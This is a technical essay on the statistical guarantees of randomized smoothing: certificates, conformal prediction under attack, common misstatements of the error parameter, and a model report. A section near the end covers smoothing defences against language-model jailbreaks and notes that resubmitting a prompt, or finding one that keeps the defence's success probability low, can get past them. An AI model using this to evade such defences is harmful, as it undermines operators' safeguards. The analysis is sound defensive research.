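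Proposition 2 still holds for foggy images, but there are fewer correct certificates and they cover smaller radii, which only a test on foggy images could show. Training on more varied images produced average gains of about 18% on the corrupted CIFAR-10 benchmarks. But the team also found that popular benchmarks favour some kinds of corruption over others, so a good score on one is weak evidence of how well a system will perform in unfamiliar conditions.

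A certificate for a clear image rarely covers a foggy version of it. Brightening every colour value of a CIFAR-10 image by 10 steps out of 255 produces a perturbation of length 2.17, which is larger than almost every certified radius in the published results.

*Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (2022) uses smoothing to guarantee a limit on how much a model's accuracy can change when the input distribution shifts by a distance ε. The model classifies a randomly perturbed copy of each input. The shift is measured by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the inputs would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

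For Gaussian noise, the bound follows from a short argument. Take two inputs at distance d. The probability that the model classifies a noisy copy correctly can differ between them by at most 2Φ(d/2σ) − 1, provided that they have the same true label. This function flattens out as d grows, so its average over all pairs is no greater than its value at the average distance. Accuracy therefore changes by at most

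2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1.

At σ = 0.5, the bound is 8 percentage points for an average shift of 0.1 and 38 for an average shift of 0.5. Such a bound holds for every shift of the given size, natural or adversarial, but someone still has to justify the value of ε. For changes such as a shift in colour, the Euclidean distance would be too large for a useful bound, so the paper uses other distances and matching kinds of noise.

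### Attackers choose their inputs

Certified accuracy is an average over inputs, but attackers can choose which inputs to attack. Suppose that attackers control 1% of the inputs, and that the 18% of ImageNet images that are classified correctly but have a certified radius below 0.5 are all vulnerable. Attacks on randomly chosen images would then add 0.18 percentage points to the error rate. Attackers who picked only vulnerable images could add a full percentage point, because every attack would succeed.

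Attackers can also choose a kind of change the certificate does not cover. Cullen and colleagues work out what a certificate in one norm implies for an attacker who measures perturbations in another. For an L2 certificate of radius R on an input with d coordinates, the attacker may be able to succeed by changing every coordinate by slightly more than R/√d. On ImageNet, where √d is 388, a radius of 0.5 covers a change of only a third of a brightness step in every colour value. Covering a full step in every value requires a radius of 1.52, and fewer than 30% of the images in the 2019 results had a correct certificate that large. Rotating an image or shifting it sideways can produce a perturbation that is far larger in L2 but that a person would barely notice.

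### Does a certificate make a system secure?

Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security, mainly because altered inputs can also receive certificates. Academic tests can use the true label to distinguish clean inputs from altered ones, but a deployed system cannot. They even say that the only reliable information a user can act on is the absence of a certificate.

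Certificates may even help an attacker. An attacker who knows the radius can narrow the search by ruling out the region where no adversarial example exists, so Cullen and colleagues recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. They also doubt that results on standard image collections carry over to other data. A radius of 2 means little by itself, because the number of other clean inputs within that distance may range from none to many, depending on the dataset.

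More broadly, they worry that the word "guarantee" will lead operators to neglect other protections, which would make certification "security theater". They accept that partial protection is in itself better than none, but argue that a false sense of safety could do more harm than the protection does good. The paper supports this claim about people's behavior mainly by analogy with differential privacy, where vague promises have sometimes served as advertising. It does not measure how operators of certified systems understand their certificates.

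The technical points are sound, but the claim about absent certificates goes too far if one can put a limit on the attacker.

### Certifying each input as it arrives

A defender of smoothing can answer that no one needs to forecast future inputs, because the system can run CERTIFY on every input it receives and act on a prediction only if the certified radius exceeds some threshold r.

Suppose an attacker has turned a clean input x into x′ with a perturbation no longer than r, and the system receives only x′. If CERTIFY returns class c at x′ with a true radius above r, then x lies within that radius, because distance is symmetric. So g(x) = c, and the attack has not changed the answer. As Cullen and colleagues point out, the certificate cannot be used to tell whether an attack took place.

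The argument holds for any choice of x and x′ made before CERTIFY draws its noise. It fails with probability at most α per call, and no data distribution comes into it. If the clean inputs do come from a known distribution, it also gives a bound on wrong answers:

P(the system acts on a wrong answer) ≤ P(g is wrong at the clean input) + α.

The first term is the ordinary error rate of g, which one can estimate from labelled, unattacked inputs. α is part of this failure rate only as a small addition to that error rate, which may be much larger. For the ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25, the sum is about 31%.

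With this protection, an attacker can make the system refuse many inputs, much as one can force PREDICT to abstain. Moving an input by a distance r can shorten the radius that its votes support by as much as r, which can push the input below the threshold. An input needs an initial radius of about 1 to be sure of still passing a threshold of 0.5 after a perturbation of 0.5. With σ = 0.5, only 37% of the ImageNet images have a correct certificate that large, so under attack the system might answer correctly on little more than a third of the images and would need another way to handle the rest.

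At 110 seconds per image, certifying a million requests would also occupy one graphics processor for about three and a half years. Using 1,000 samples instead of 100,000 would cut that to about 13 days. The reductions in sample count that Seferis and colleagues studied matter most in deployment, because a person or a machine is waiting for each answer.

An operator who certifies every input can also track the radii over time without labels. If the share of inputs that pass the threshold drops from one week to the next, conditions may have changed or someone may be attacking the system. A steady share is less informative, because the operator still needs labelled inputs from current use to check whether the accepted answers are right.

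## Can one guarantee cover both the noise and the inputs?

One guarantee can cover both the sampling noise and the inputs, but it holds on average over inputs, not for each input. The usual tool is conformal prediction, which returns a set of labels instead of a single label. The set contains the true label for at least a chosen share of new inputs, such as 90%.

In the common version, split conformal prediction, one sets aside m labelled inputs that played no part in training. These form the calibration set. A score S(x, y) between 0 and 1 measures how badly label y fits input x, for example 1 minus the probability that the network assigns to y. One computes the score of the true label for every calibration input, sorts the scores, and takes as threshold τ the one at rank (1 − κ)(m + 1), rounded up. The prediction set for a new input consists of all labels with a score of at most τ, and

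P[the set contains the true label] ≥ 1 − κ.

This probability is called coverage, and it is over the calibration inputs and the new input together. (Researchers usually write α for κ, but it has nothing to do with the α of CERTIFY.)

The guarantee requires the m + 1 inputs to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable, as it is for independent draws from one distribution. The new input's score is then equally likely to take any rank among the m + 1 scores. If m = 99 and κ = 0.1, τ is the 90th smallest calibration score, and the new score is at or below τ with probability at least 90%. A poor classifier produces larger sets, but coverage is still at least 90%.

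### How smoothing protects coverage

An attacked input is no longer exchangeable with the calibration set, and small perturbations can push coverage far below the target. Gendler, Weng, Daniel and Romano proposed a defence in *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction* (2022). They replace the score with its average over smoothing noise, S̄(x, y) = E[S(x + ε, y)]. By the same half-space argument that gives the certified radius, a perturbation δ can raise this average only so far:

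Φ⁻¹(S̄(x + δ, y)) ≤ Φ⁻¹(S̄(x, y)) + ‖δ‖₂/σ.

Adding r/σ to the threshold on the Φ⁻¹ scale protects against perturbations of length up to r. If the true label is in the ordinary prediction set for the clean input, it is also in the enlarged set for the perturbed input, so coverage stays at 1 − κ or above. This coverage is a probability over randomly drawn clean inputs, and it holds even if each input receives its worst-case perturbation.

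### The missing sampling error

The argument needs the exact average S̄, which nobody can compute. In practice, one estimates it by averaging the scores of N noisy copies. Yan, Romano and Weng (2024) point out in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* that the original method never bounds the error of this estimate. Romano and Weng also co-wrote the original paper. In *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024), a separate team accepts the criticism.

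A simple example confirms that the uncorrected guarantee can fail. Suppose the score is 0 on one side of a flat boundary and 1 on the other, and every input lies exactly on the boundary, so the exact average for the true label is always 0.5. With N = 256 and a large calibration set, the estimates scatter around 0.5, and the threshold for 90% coverage is about 0.539. An attack of length 0.5σ raises the exact average to 0.691 and the method raises the threshold to 0.725, but only about 87.5% of the new estimates fall below it. At 2σ, the average is 0.977 and the threshold is 0.982. The gap between them is much smaller than the scatter, and coverage drops to about 69%.

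The omission did less harm on real networks. When Yan and colleagues attacked the uncorrected method with a coverage target of 90%, its prediction sets still contained the true label for 93.5% of CIFAR-10 images and 94.1% of ImageNet images. The original proof was wrong for the method as people ran it, but these experiments don't show a failure of coverage.

The threshold τ depends on every calibration input, so accounting for the estimation error would require a bound at each one. Yan and colleagues note that this has the same problem as certifying a whole test set: with 10,000 bounds at 99.9% confidence each, there may be almost no chance that all of them hold. They instead use the average over N noisy copies, Ŝ, as the score itself rather than as an approximation. Ŝ is random, but each input gets fresh noise by the same procedure, so the scores remain exchangeable and the calibration step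 needs no error bound.

Only the step from the clean test input to the attacked one still needs the exact average. Their Theorem 1 states that, if ‖x̃ − x‖₂ ≤ r, then with probability at least 1 − 2β,

Ŝ(x̃, y) − b ≤ Φ[Φ⁻¹(Ŝ(x, y) + b) + r/σ], where b = √(ln(1/β)/(2N)).

Here x is the clean test input, x̃ the attacked one and y the true label. The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to the estimates at x and x̃, which gives a term b for each, and each bound fails with probability at most β. The system sees only x̃, so the noise at x is drawn only in the proof.

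The guarantee follows as their Corollary 2. Take τ from the calibration scores at coverage 1 − κ + 2β instead of 1 − κ, and include every label k for which

Ŝ(x̃, k) ≤ Φ[Φ⁻¹(τ + b) + r/σ] + b.

The set then contains the true label with probability at least 1 − κ. The number of classes does not appear in the formula because coverage depends only on the true label's score.

### A divided error budget

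Yan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 settings are κ = 0.1, β = 0.001, N = 256, σ = 0.25 and r = 0.125, with 4,750 calibration inputs. The total error budget is 10%, of which 0.2 percentage points (2β) are for sampling noise and 9.8 are for the choice of inputs. Over 10,000 attacked images, the expected number of prediction sets without the true label is therefore at most 1,000, with 20 budgeted for noise and 980 for inputs.

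Setting aside the 0.2% barely changes the threshold, which moves from the 4,276th smallest calibration score to the 4,286th. The term b has a much larger effect because it is 0.116 at 256 samples and enters the formula twice. The table gives the highest score at which a label still enters the set, for two possible values of τ.

| Noisy copies per input | b | Cutoff if τ = 0.5 | Cutoff if τ = 0.7 |
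|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| 4,096 | 0.029 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 1,024 | 0.058 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 256 | 0.116 | 0.90 | above 1 |

No score exceeds 1, so in the last cell every label enters the set. With 256 samples this happens whenever τ is above about 0.64.

Moving more of the budget to noise barely reduces b. With β = 0.01, 2% goes to noise and 8% to inputs, and b falls only to 0.095. Since b is proportional to 1/√N, using four times as many samples halves it.

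### What the correction does to the sets

With the correction and the original score, the method returned every label for every image on all three datasets that Yan and colleagues tested. These sets have 100% coverage but give no information about which label is correct.

They made the sets useful again by changing the score. They replaced each score with its rank among the scores of 500 further labelled inputs, then applied a steep S-shaped curve centred on the 90th percentile. This pushes most scores toward 0 or 1 and leaves few near the threshold, so raising the threshold admits fewer extra labels. The theorem still applies because it holds for any score between 0 and 1. The table gives average set sizes at a coverage target of 90%.

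| Dataset | Radius | Uncorrected | Corrected | Corrected, new score, 256 samples | Corrected, new score, 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 0.125 | 2.1 | 10 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 0.125 | 14.3 | 100 | 26.1 | 12.4 |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 0.25 | 16.6 | 1,000 | 59.1 | 10.3 |

The uncorrected sizes come from attacked images, so the comparison is rough. The last column looks better than the uncorrected one only because it uses the new, better score. With that score, the uncorrected method's averages are 1.8, 10.8 and 8.5.

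The ImageNet results with the new score also rely on replacing Hoeffding's bound at the attacked input with an empirical Bernstein bound, which uses the measured variance of the noisy scores. Without this change, the ImageNet sets at 256 samples still contained all 1,000 labels. Even with the Bernstein bound, the average set size of 59.1 is unstable, with a standard deviation of 136 over 50 random splits of the data. That is about what one would see if a single split returned every label and the other 49 averaged 40.

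### Getting by with fewer samples

A second line of work again bounds the error at the calibration inputs. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) gets tighter bounds under attack than Gendler and colleagues by using the whole distribution of an input's noisy scores instead of only the mean. It still needs thousands of samples. In *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025) report that the earlier method's prediction sets grow sharply below 2,000 samples per input, and that on ImageNet it returns every label at 90% coverage even with 2,000.

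Their own method turns each noisy score into a yes-or-no vote. A label enters the set if at least 60%, say, of the noisy copies score it above a cutoff, and calibration fixes the cutoff so that the true label passes for 90% of inputs. The robustness theorem then shows how far an attack can reduce a 60% share. At σ = 0.5 and r = 0.25, it can fall to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.6) − 0.25/0.5) = 0.40,

so the robust sets accept every label with at least 40% of the votes. This one calculation serves for all inputs and labels.

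Votes also allow Clopper–Pearson bounds, which are tighter than bounds on an average score. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski compute one for each calibration input and one for each class at the test input. They divide a total error probability η for the sampling noise equally among these bounds, and raise the calibration target from 1 − κ to 1 − κ + η. This union bound is practical because they use only 100 to 250 calibration inputs, rather than the 10,000 for which it looked hopeless. With 200 calibration inputs, ten classes and η = 1%, each bound has an error level of about 5 in 100,000, which is easily manageable.

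On CIFAR-10, about 150 samples per input are enough for small sets. For L1 perturbations, the method can also use Levine and Feizi's exact vote counts. All of κ is then available for the inputs, because none is needed for the noise.

*Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* avoids smoothing noise by propagating bounds through the network. Its evaluation uses a radius of 0.02, less than a tenth of the 0.25 in the example above. At that radius, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski report that their own method's prediction sets are half the size.

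### One noisy copy

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, reduce the number of samples to one. They add noise once to each calibration input and once to the test input, and run ordinary conformal prediction on the results. There is no average to estimate and so no sampling error to bound. For any one input, the probability over noise that the set contains the true label is itself a smoothed quantity, like p_A, and an attack can lower it only as far as the theorem allows. If coverage is 1 − κ′ on clean inputs, coverage under attack is at least

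Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − κ′) − r/σ).

At σ = 0.5 and r = 0.25, calibrating for 96.3% guarantees 90% under attack.

The theorem applies to each input separately, while conformal prediction guarantees only the average over inputs. The theorem's bound still holds for the average because the function above is convex in the clean coverage, so the average of the bounds for individual inputs is at least the bound for the average coverage. Suppose half the inputs have a coverage of 100% over the noise and the other half 80%. The average coverage is 90%, for which the formula gives a lower bound of 78.3%. Applied to each half separately, the formula gives 100% and 63.4%, or 81.7% on average.

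On ImageNet, the sets were about as large as those of the voting method with 64 to 128 samples. With a large image model behind a diffusion denoiser, processing 5,000 images took under three minutes, compared with nearly six hours for the voting method at 128 samples. However, the same image can get quite different sets on different runs. The guarantee under attack also requires the noise to be random, and Zargarbashi and colleagues warn that an attacker can break coverage if the noise is fixed.

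### Approving a prediction instead of listing labels

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* applies the single-copy idea to certificates. Its method, ProxC, approves a prediction if the network's confidence on one noisy copy of the input exceeds a threshold. The guarantee limits the share of all inputs for which ProxC approves a prediction that an attack has changed. The experiments set this limit at 5%.

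To set the threshold, one runs the full smoothing certificate on a few hundred unlabelled calibration inputs and counts how many of the uncertified ones ProxC would approve. If k is that count and n is the number of calibration inputs, (k + 1)/(n + 1) must not exceed Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ). At σ = 0.5, this limit is 2.7% for r = 0.14, 0.4% for r = 0.5 and 0.08% for r = 0.75. Meeting the 0.08% limit requires at least about 1,200 calibration inputs, even if k is zero. The experiments used at most 500, and the published results for this version of ProxC stop at r = 0.5.

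The calibration certificates can also be false, with a total probability of 0.1%. This brings the error budget to 5.1%, of which 5% covers the inputs together with the noise on the single copy, and 0.1% covers the noise used to compute the certificates.

On ImageNet at r = 0.14, ProxC approved 56% of images, while smoothing with 2,000 samples certified 70%. At r = 0.5, the rates were 29% and 55%. ProxC needed 51 runs of the network per image, 50 of them to choose the label. As with CERTIFY, the share of approvals that are wrong can exceed the stated error. If ProxC approves attacked images at the same rates, up to 9% of those approvals could be wrong at r = 0.14 and up to 18% at r = 0.5. The measured rate of false approvals at r = 0.14 was 2.3% of all images, well below the limit.

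### What an average leaves open

Coverage of 90% can be an average of 95% on nine tenths of the inputs and 45% on the rest. If the rest are night-time photographs or patients with a rare disease, the guarantee does not show that their coverage is lower. One can calibrate separately for each subgroup identified in advance, but each needs its own calibration inputs. The guarantee also does not hold separately for small sets, which people are most likely to act on. In the experiments of Zargarbashi and colleagues, sets with at most five or ten labels did exceed the coverage target, but no theorem ensures this.

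The probability also averages over calibration sets, while a deployed system uses only one. With 199 calibration inputs and a target of 90%, coverage on clean inputs varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about two percentage points, and roughly one set in twenty gives coverage below 86%. With 4,750 inputs, the standard deviation is about 0.4 points.

Exchangeability is the hardest condition to meet, since it fails if operating conditions change after calibration or if an attacker chooses which inputs the system receives. These methods let the attacker perturb an input by up to r, but the clean input must come from the same distribution as the calibration set. An attacker who submits only images that are hard for the network to classify can push coverage below 90% without perturbing anything, although CERTIFY's α still holds for those images.

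## How are these guarantees misstated, and what would a correct report say?

Proposition 2 limits the probability of a false certificate, for one fixed input, over the noise that CERTIFY draws. Authors who shorten this to a phrase have to leave something out, and each omission can lead to a different misreading. The examples, which date from 2019 to 2026, come from five leads chosen in advance, four web searches and two searches of research preprints. They are not a random sample, so they can show that an error occurs but not how common it is.

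### One certificate or all of them

Cohen and colleagues write that they ran CERTIFY with α = 0.001 in all experiments, so there was "at most a 0.1% chance" that it returned a radius in which g was not robust. This is correct for one input. But the sentence begins by mentioning all the experiments, so a reader could easily think the 0.1% covers every certificate in the paper. For the 500 ImageNet images alone, the chance of at least one false certificate could be as high as 39%. Adding "for each input" would remove the ambiguity.

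The README for the paper's code (archived by Ecosyste.ms) defines certified accuracy as the accuracy that g "will provably attain" under any attack of a given size, but the figures it lists came from sampling. The paper labels such figures "approximate", so the README is wrong to present them as provable, though the error is only about a percentage point. The README correctly lists the 19% at radius 2 under σ = 1.0 and zero under σ = 0.5, which confirms that the paper's summary table contains a mistake.

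### A wrong answer or an abstention

Fischer and colleagues write of PREDICT, "With probability at most α it will abstain". This is wrong because α limits the probability of a wrong answer, and PREDICT can abstain far more often than that. The mistake doesn't affect SegCertify. They later correctly distinguish returning a class when the model should abstain (a type I error) from abstaining unnecessarily (a type II error), and they control the type I error.

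Two sentences later, they make a different mistake, about CERTIFY. They say that once CERTIFY has returned a radius, the guarantee holds with probability 1 − α, which is far from true near a tie between two classes.

According to a comment in smoothing code on GitHub, with probability at least 1 − α, "the class returned by this method will equal g(x)". This is wrong because it leaves out abstentions. Two other projects contain the same comment, one on GitHub that adds a clustering option and another for other kinds of transformation. People evidently copied the wording along with the code, so the three cases count as one error.

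The README correctly says that, with probability at least 1 − α, this function will "either abstain or return g(x)". But it describes the output of PREDICT as either an abstention or a class that equals g(x) with that probability, which is ambiguous because it could mean that 99.9% of the returned classes match g.

### What to call α

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox documentation page *certification randomized smoothing* describes alpha as "The failure probability of smoothing". A user could take "failure" to mean a misclassification, a successful attack or an abstention. A clear description would be "maximum probability of a false certificate, per input".

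The README and Cullen et al. both call alpha "the confidence level", but the confidence level is 1 − α, or 99.9% at the usual setting of α = 0.001. If a user takes the name literally and sets alpha to 0.999, the lower bound overestimates p_A in about 99.9% of runs instead of 0.1%. The mistake is hard to notice from the radius, which rises only from 0.632 to 0.649 with 90,000 of 100,000 votes and σ = 0.5.

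Rosenfeld writes in his tutorial that a certificate is true only with high probability, and that "by taking more samples, we can increase this probability". This is right if the radius stays fixed, but in CERTIFY the user sets α and the number of samples separately, so more samples give a larger radius at the same α.

### A constant prediction or a correct one

In the slides for their talk at ICML, a machine learning conference, Cohen and colleagues promise answers "guaranteed to be correct with arbitrarily high probability". The slide is about evaluating g, so "correct" means equal to g(x). Someone who sees only this line could think it means equal to the true label, but g misclassified about 30% of the ImageNet images in one test. Rosenfeld avoids the problem by explaining that if a certified prediction is wrong, "it would have been wrong anyways".

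*LipNeXt* (2026), which certifies networks without sampling, criticises smoothing because "adversarial examples may be incorrectly certified as robust", and says the rate of such false positives is usually below 0.1%. This is wrong because α limits a different error, an overstated radius, which can occur at any input, attacked or not. An adversarial example can also receive a true certificate, and α does not limit how often that happens. Removing the sampling would not help, because *LipNeXt*'s own certificates also guarantee only that the prediction stays the same.

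### A ceiling or a failure rate

The most serious misreading would be that a smoothed classifier is "99.9% robust" or fails once in a thousand uses. A web search found no page using the first phrase, and none of the examples makes the second claim outright.

*Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2023) states that smoothing may produce a false positive "around 0.1% of the time". This refers to false certificates rather than failures of the system, but "around" is wrong because 0.1% is α, an upper limit on the rate. At a radius fixed in advance, the actual rate can be thousands of times lower. The correct wording is "in at most 0.1% of calls, on average".

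*A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (Hu, Leino and colleagues, 2023) refers to "a 0.1% false positive certification rate". In statistics, a false positive rate is the share of true negatives that test positive, so with "at most" in front, the phrase would correctly describe inputs that are not robust at a given radius. But many readers will take it to mean the share of certificates that are false, which α alone does not limit to 0.1%.

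A search for "99.9% robust" returned an unsigned tutorial, adversarialml-dev's *Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. It correctly says the probability is "over the sampling randomness", but applies it to a given input and radius, as if the certificate already existed. The guarantee also requires exact arithmetic, because Voráček and Hein produced false certificates through rounding.

Voráček correctly and concisely describes α as the allowed "probability of incorrectly claiming robustness", and adds in a footnote that this applies to one input, one model and one radius.

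### Smoothing defences for language models

Researchers have adapted smoothing to protect language models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce content it should refuse. *SmoothLLM* (2023) randomly changes characters in N copies of a prompt and runs the model on each. The defence succeeds if at least half of the copies fail to jailbreak the model.

In that paper, α is the probability that one randomly changed copy does not jailbreak the model. A high α is therefore good, whereas in CERTIFY a low one is. For a fixed prompt, the probability that the defence succeeds is

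Σ C(N, t) αᵗ(1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N,

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t of the N copies. If α = 0.8 and N = 10, this is 99.4%.

The 99.4% is the defence's success rate against one particular prompt, over the defence's own random changes, though it resembles a confidence level. If an attacker submits the same prompt 100 times and the defence draws new changes each time, the chance that at least one attempt gets through is about 47%. Estimating a success rate across different attacks would require data on the prompts attackers send.

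*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) points out that the *SmoothLLM* certificate relies on a strong assumption, that an attack never works once k or more of its characters have changed. The paper instead allows the attack to survive such changes with a small probability ε. Its summary for practitioners is that "with probability at least 1−ε, any perturbation of at least k characters" neutralises the jailbreak.

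A random change of at least k characters neutralises the attack with probability at least 1 − ε. It is wrong to say that any such change neutralises it, because if ε is 5%, up to one in twenty changed copies may still jailbreak the model. The value of ε is also an assumption about a particular attack, which somebody has to check by experiment.

The title of *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) is stronger than its theorem, which guarantees a success probability of at least 1 − ε if α exceeds a threshold. The threshold falls as N grows. In the *SmoothLLM* formula, a 99% success rate requires an α of about 0.78 with N = 10 copies and 0.61 with N = 100. The theorem is worded correctly, but "guaranteed" in the title is ambiguous. Nobody knows α for a prompt that an attacker has yet to write, and the attacker will look for one that keeps α low.

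### When short forms do no harm

One defence of the short forms is that the numerical correction is small. For 500 images it lowers certified accuracy by about one percentage point, and Cohen and colleagues said openly that they left it out. This is a good defence of uncorrected scores when the radius is well below the ceiling, the noise is independent across images and the methods being compared differ by several points. Readers who only want to know which of two classifiers scored higher don't need the correction.

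This defence of loose wording doesn't cover wordings that replace one quantity with another. The correction concerns false certificates, so its size is irrelevant if a reader takes α to be the abstention rate, the error rate of g or the chance of a successful attack. Each of these can be hundreds of times larger than α. The defence also fails for claims that every certificate in a set is true. *SmoothLLM* uses so few copies of the prompt that the randomness of a single run matters a great deal.

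### Sampled and deterministic certificates side by side

Most of the papers that criticise randomized smoothing for its 0.1% failure probability propose methods based on Lipschitz constants. A Lipschitz constant K limits how fast a function's output can change as its input changes. If a network's score for the leading class exceeds every other score by more than √2·K·r, no perturbation of length r can change the prediction. Checking this takes one run of the network and no sampling.

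Smoothing has the same structure underneath. Let p_c(x) be the probability that f returns class c at x under the smoothing noise. As *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of these methods, explains, Φ⁻¹(p_c(x)) can change by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. The difference between two classes can therefore change by at most 2/σ, and the leading class keeps its lead for a distance of at least

(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)) / (2/σ) = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

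which is the radius in the robustness theorem. The theorem itself is therefore deterministic, and the uncertainty comes only from the sampling.

Tables and leaderboards often have to place deterministic and high-probability certificates together. When Cohen and colleagues compared smoothing with the method of Wong and colleagues, they explained in the caption that smoothing's guarantees hold with high probability, while those of the other method are deterministic. They therefore plotted "approximate" certified accuracy for smoothing and certified accuracy for the other method. A leaderboard with a single column of scores doesn't show this distinction.

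But the 0.1% is one of the smaller differences between the entries. Researchers typically test smoothing on 1% of the ImageNet validation set, or 500 images, while Lipschitz methods are fast enough for all 50,000. The choice of images therefore adds about ten times as much uncertainty to a smoothing score as to a Lipschitz score. Networks and training data differ too. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* raised the best deterministic scores by up to 8.5 points by improving the architecture and adding generated training images.

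Even with these corrections, smoothing was ahead of deterministic certification on ImageNet in 2023. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* reports a certified accuracy of 35.0% at an L2 radius of 36/255, or 0.14. The 2019 smoothing result is 49% at the much larger radius of 0.5, or about 39% after deductions for both the noise and the choice of images.

*Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees* (2024) states that models with deterministic guarantees have lower accuracies than those with "stochastic guarantees". This claim is too broad because it doesn't specify a norm. For L1 perturbations, Levine and Feizi's deterministic method had already outperformed earlier randomized methods in 2021.

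*LipNeXt* argues that even a 0.1% chance of error makes smoothing unsuitable where guarantees must be absolute, and that lowering that chance requires many more samples. The second claim is exaggerated. With the same number of samples, a much lower error probability α barely shortens certified radii, except those near the maximum certifiable radius.

A deterministic certificate can also be false if the computation behind it is inaccurate. Hu, Zou and colleagues estimate the Lipschitz constants of their residual layers with the power method, which approaches the true value from below over repeated steps. If it stops too early, the estimates are too low and the certified radius may be too large. The better argument for deterministic methods is that their certificate covers the network that actually runs, whereas a smoothed system has to sample again for each prediction and may abstain.

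### A model report

The 2019 ImageNet result at radius 0.5 can serve as an example. Cohen and colleagues chose the best of three noise levels for that radius using the same 500 images, so a careful correction divides the allowed error among the three classifiers. This lowers the guaranteed accuracy on those images from 48.0% to 47.8%. The published tables combine CERTIFY's abstentions with its wrong classes, so the number of abstentions has to stay blank, though the raw data in the code repository should supply it. A correct report could read:

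> CERTIFY returned the correct class with an L2 radius of at least 0.5 for 49% of 500 images, which were every hundredth image in the ImageNet validation set. Pixel values range from 0 to 1. The base classifier was a ResNet-50 trained with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.25, the best of three noise levels at this radius. CERTIFY used 100 noise samples per image to choose the class and 100,000 fresh ones to bound its probability. It abstained on ___ images, which count as failures. For each image, the probability of a false certificate, over the noise drawn for that image, is at most α = 0.001. The 49% may include false certificates. Allowing for them, the smoothed classifier g is correct and robust to all L2 perturbations shorter than 0.5 on at least 47.8% of these 500 images, with 99.9% confidence, assuming independent noise for each image. For new images collected in the same way, the share is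 at least 38.4% at the same confidence. These results do not give the failure rate on other kinds of images or under larger perturbations.
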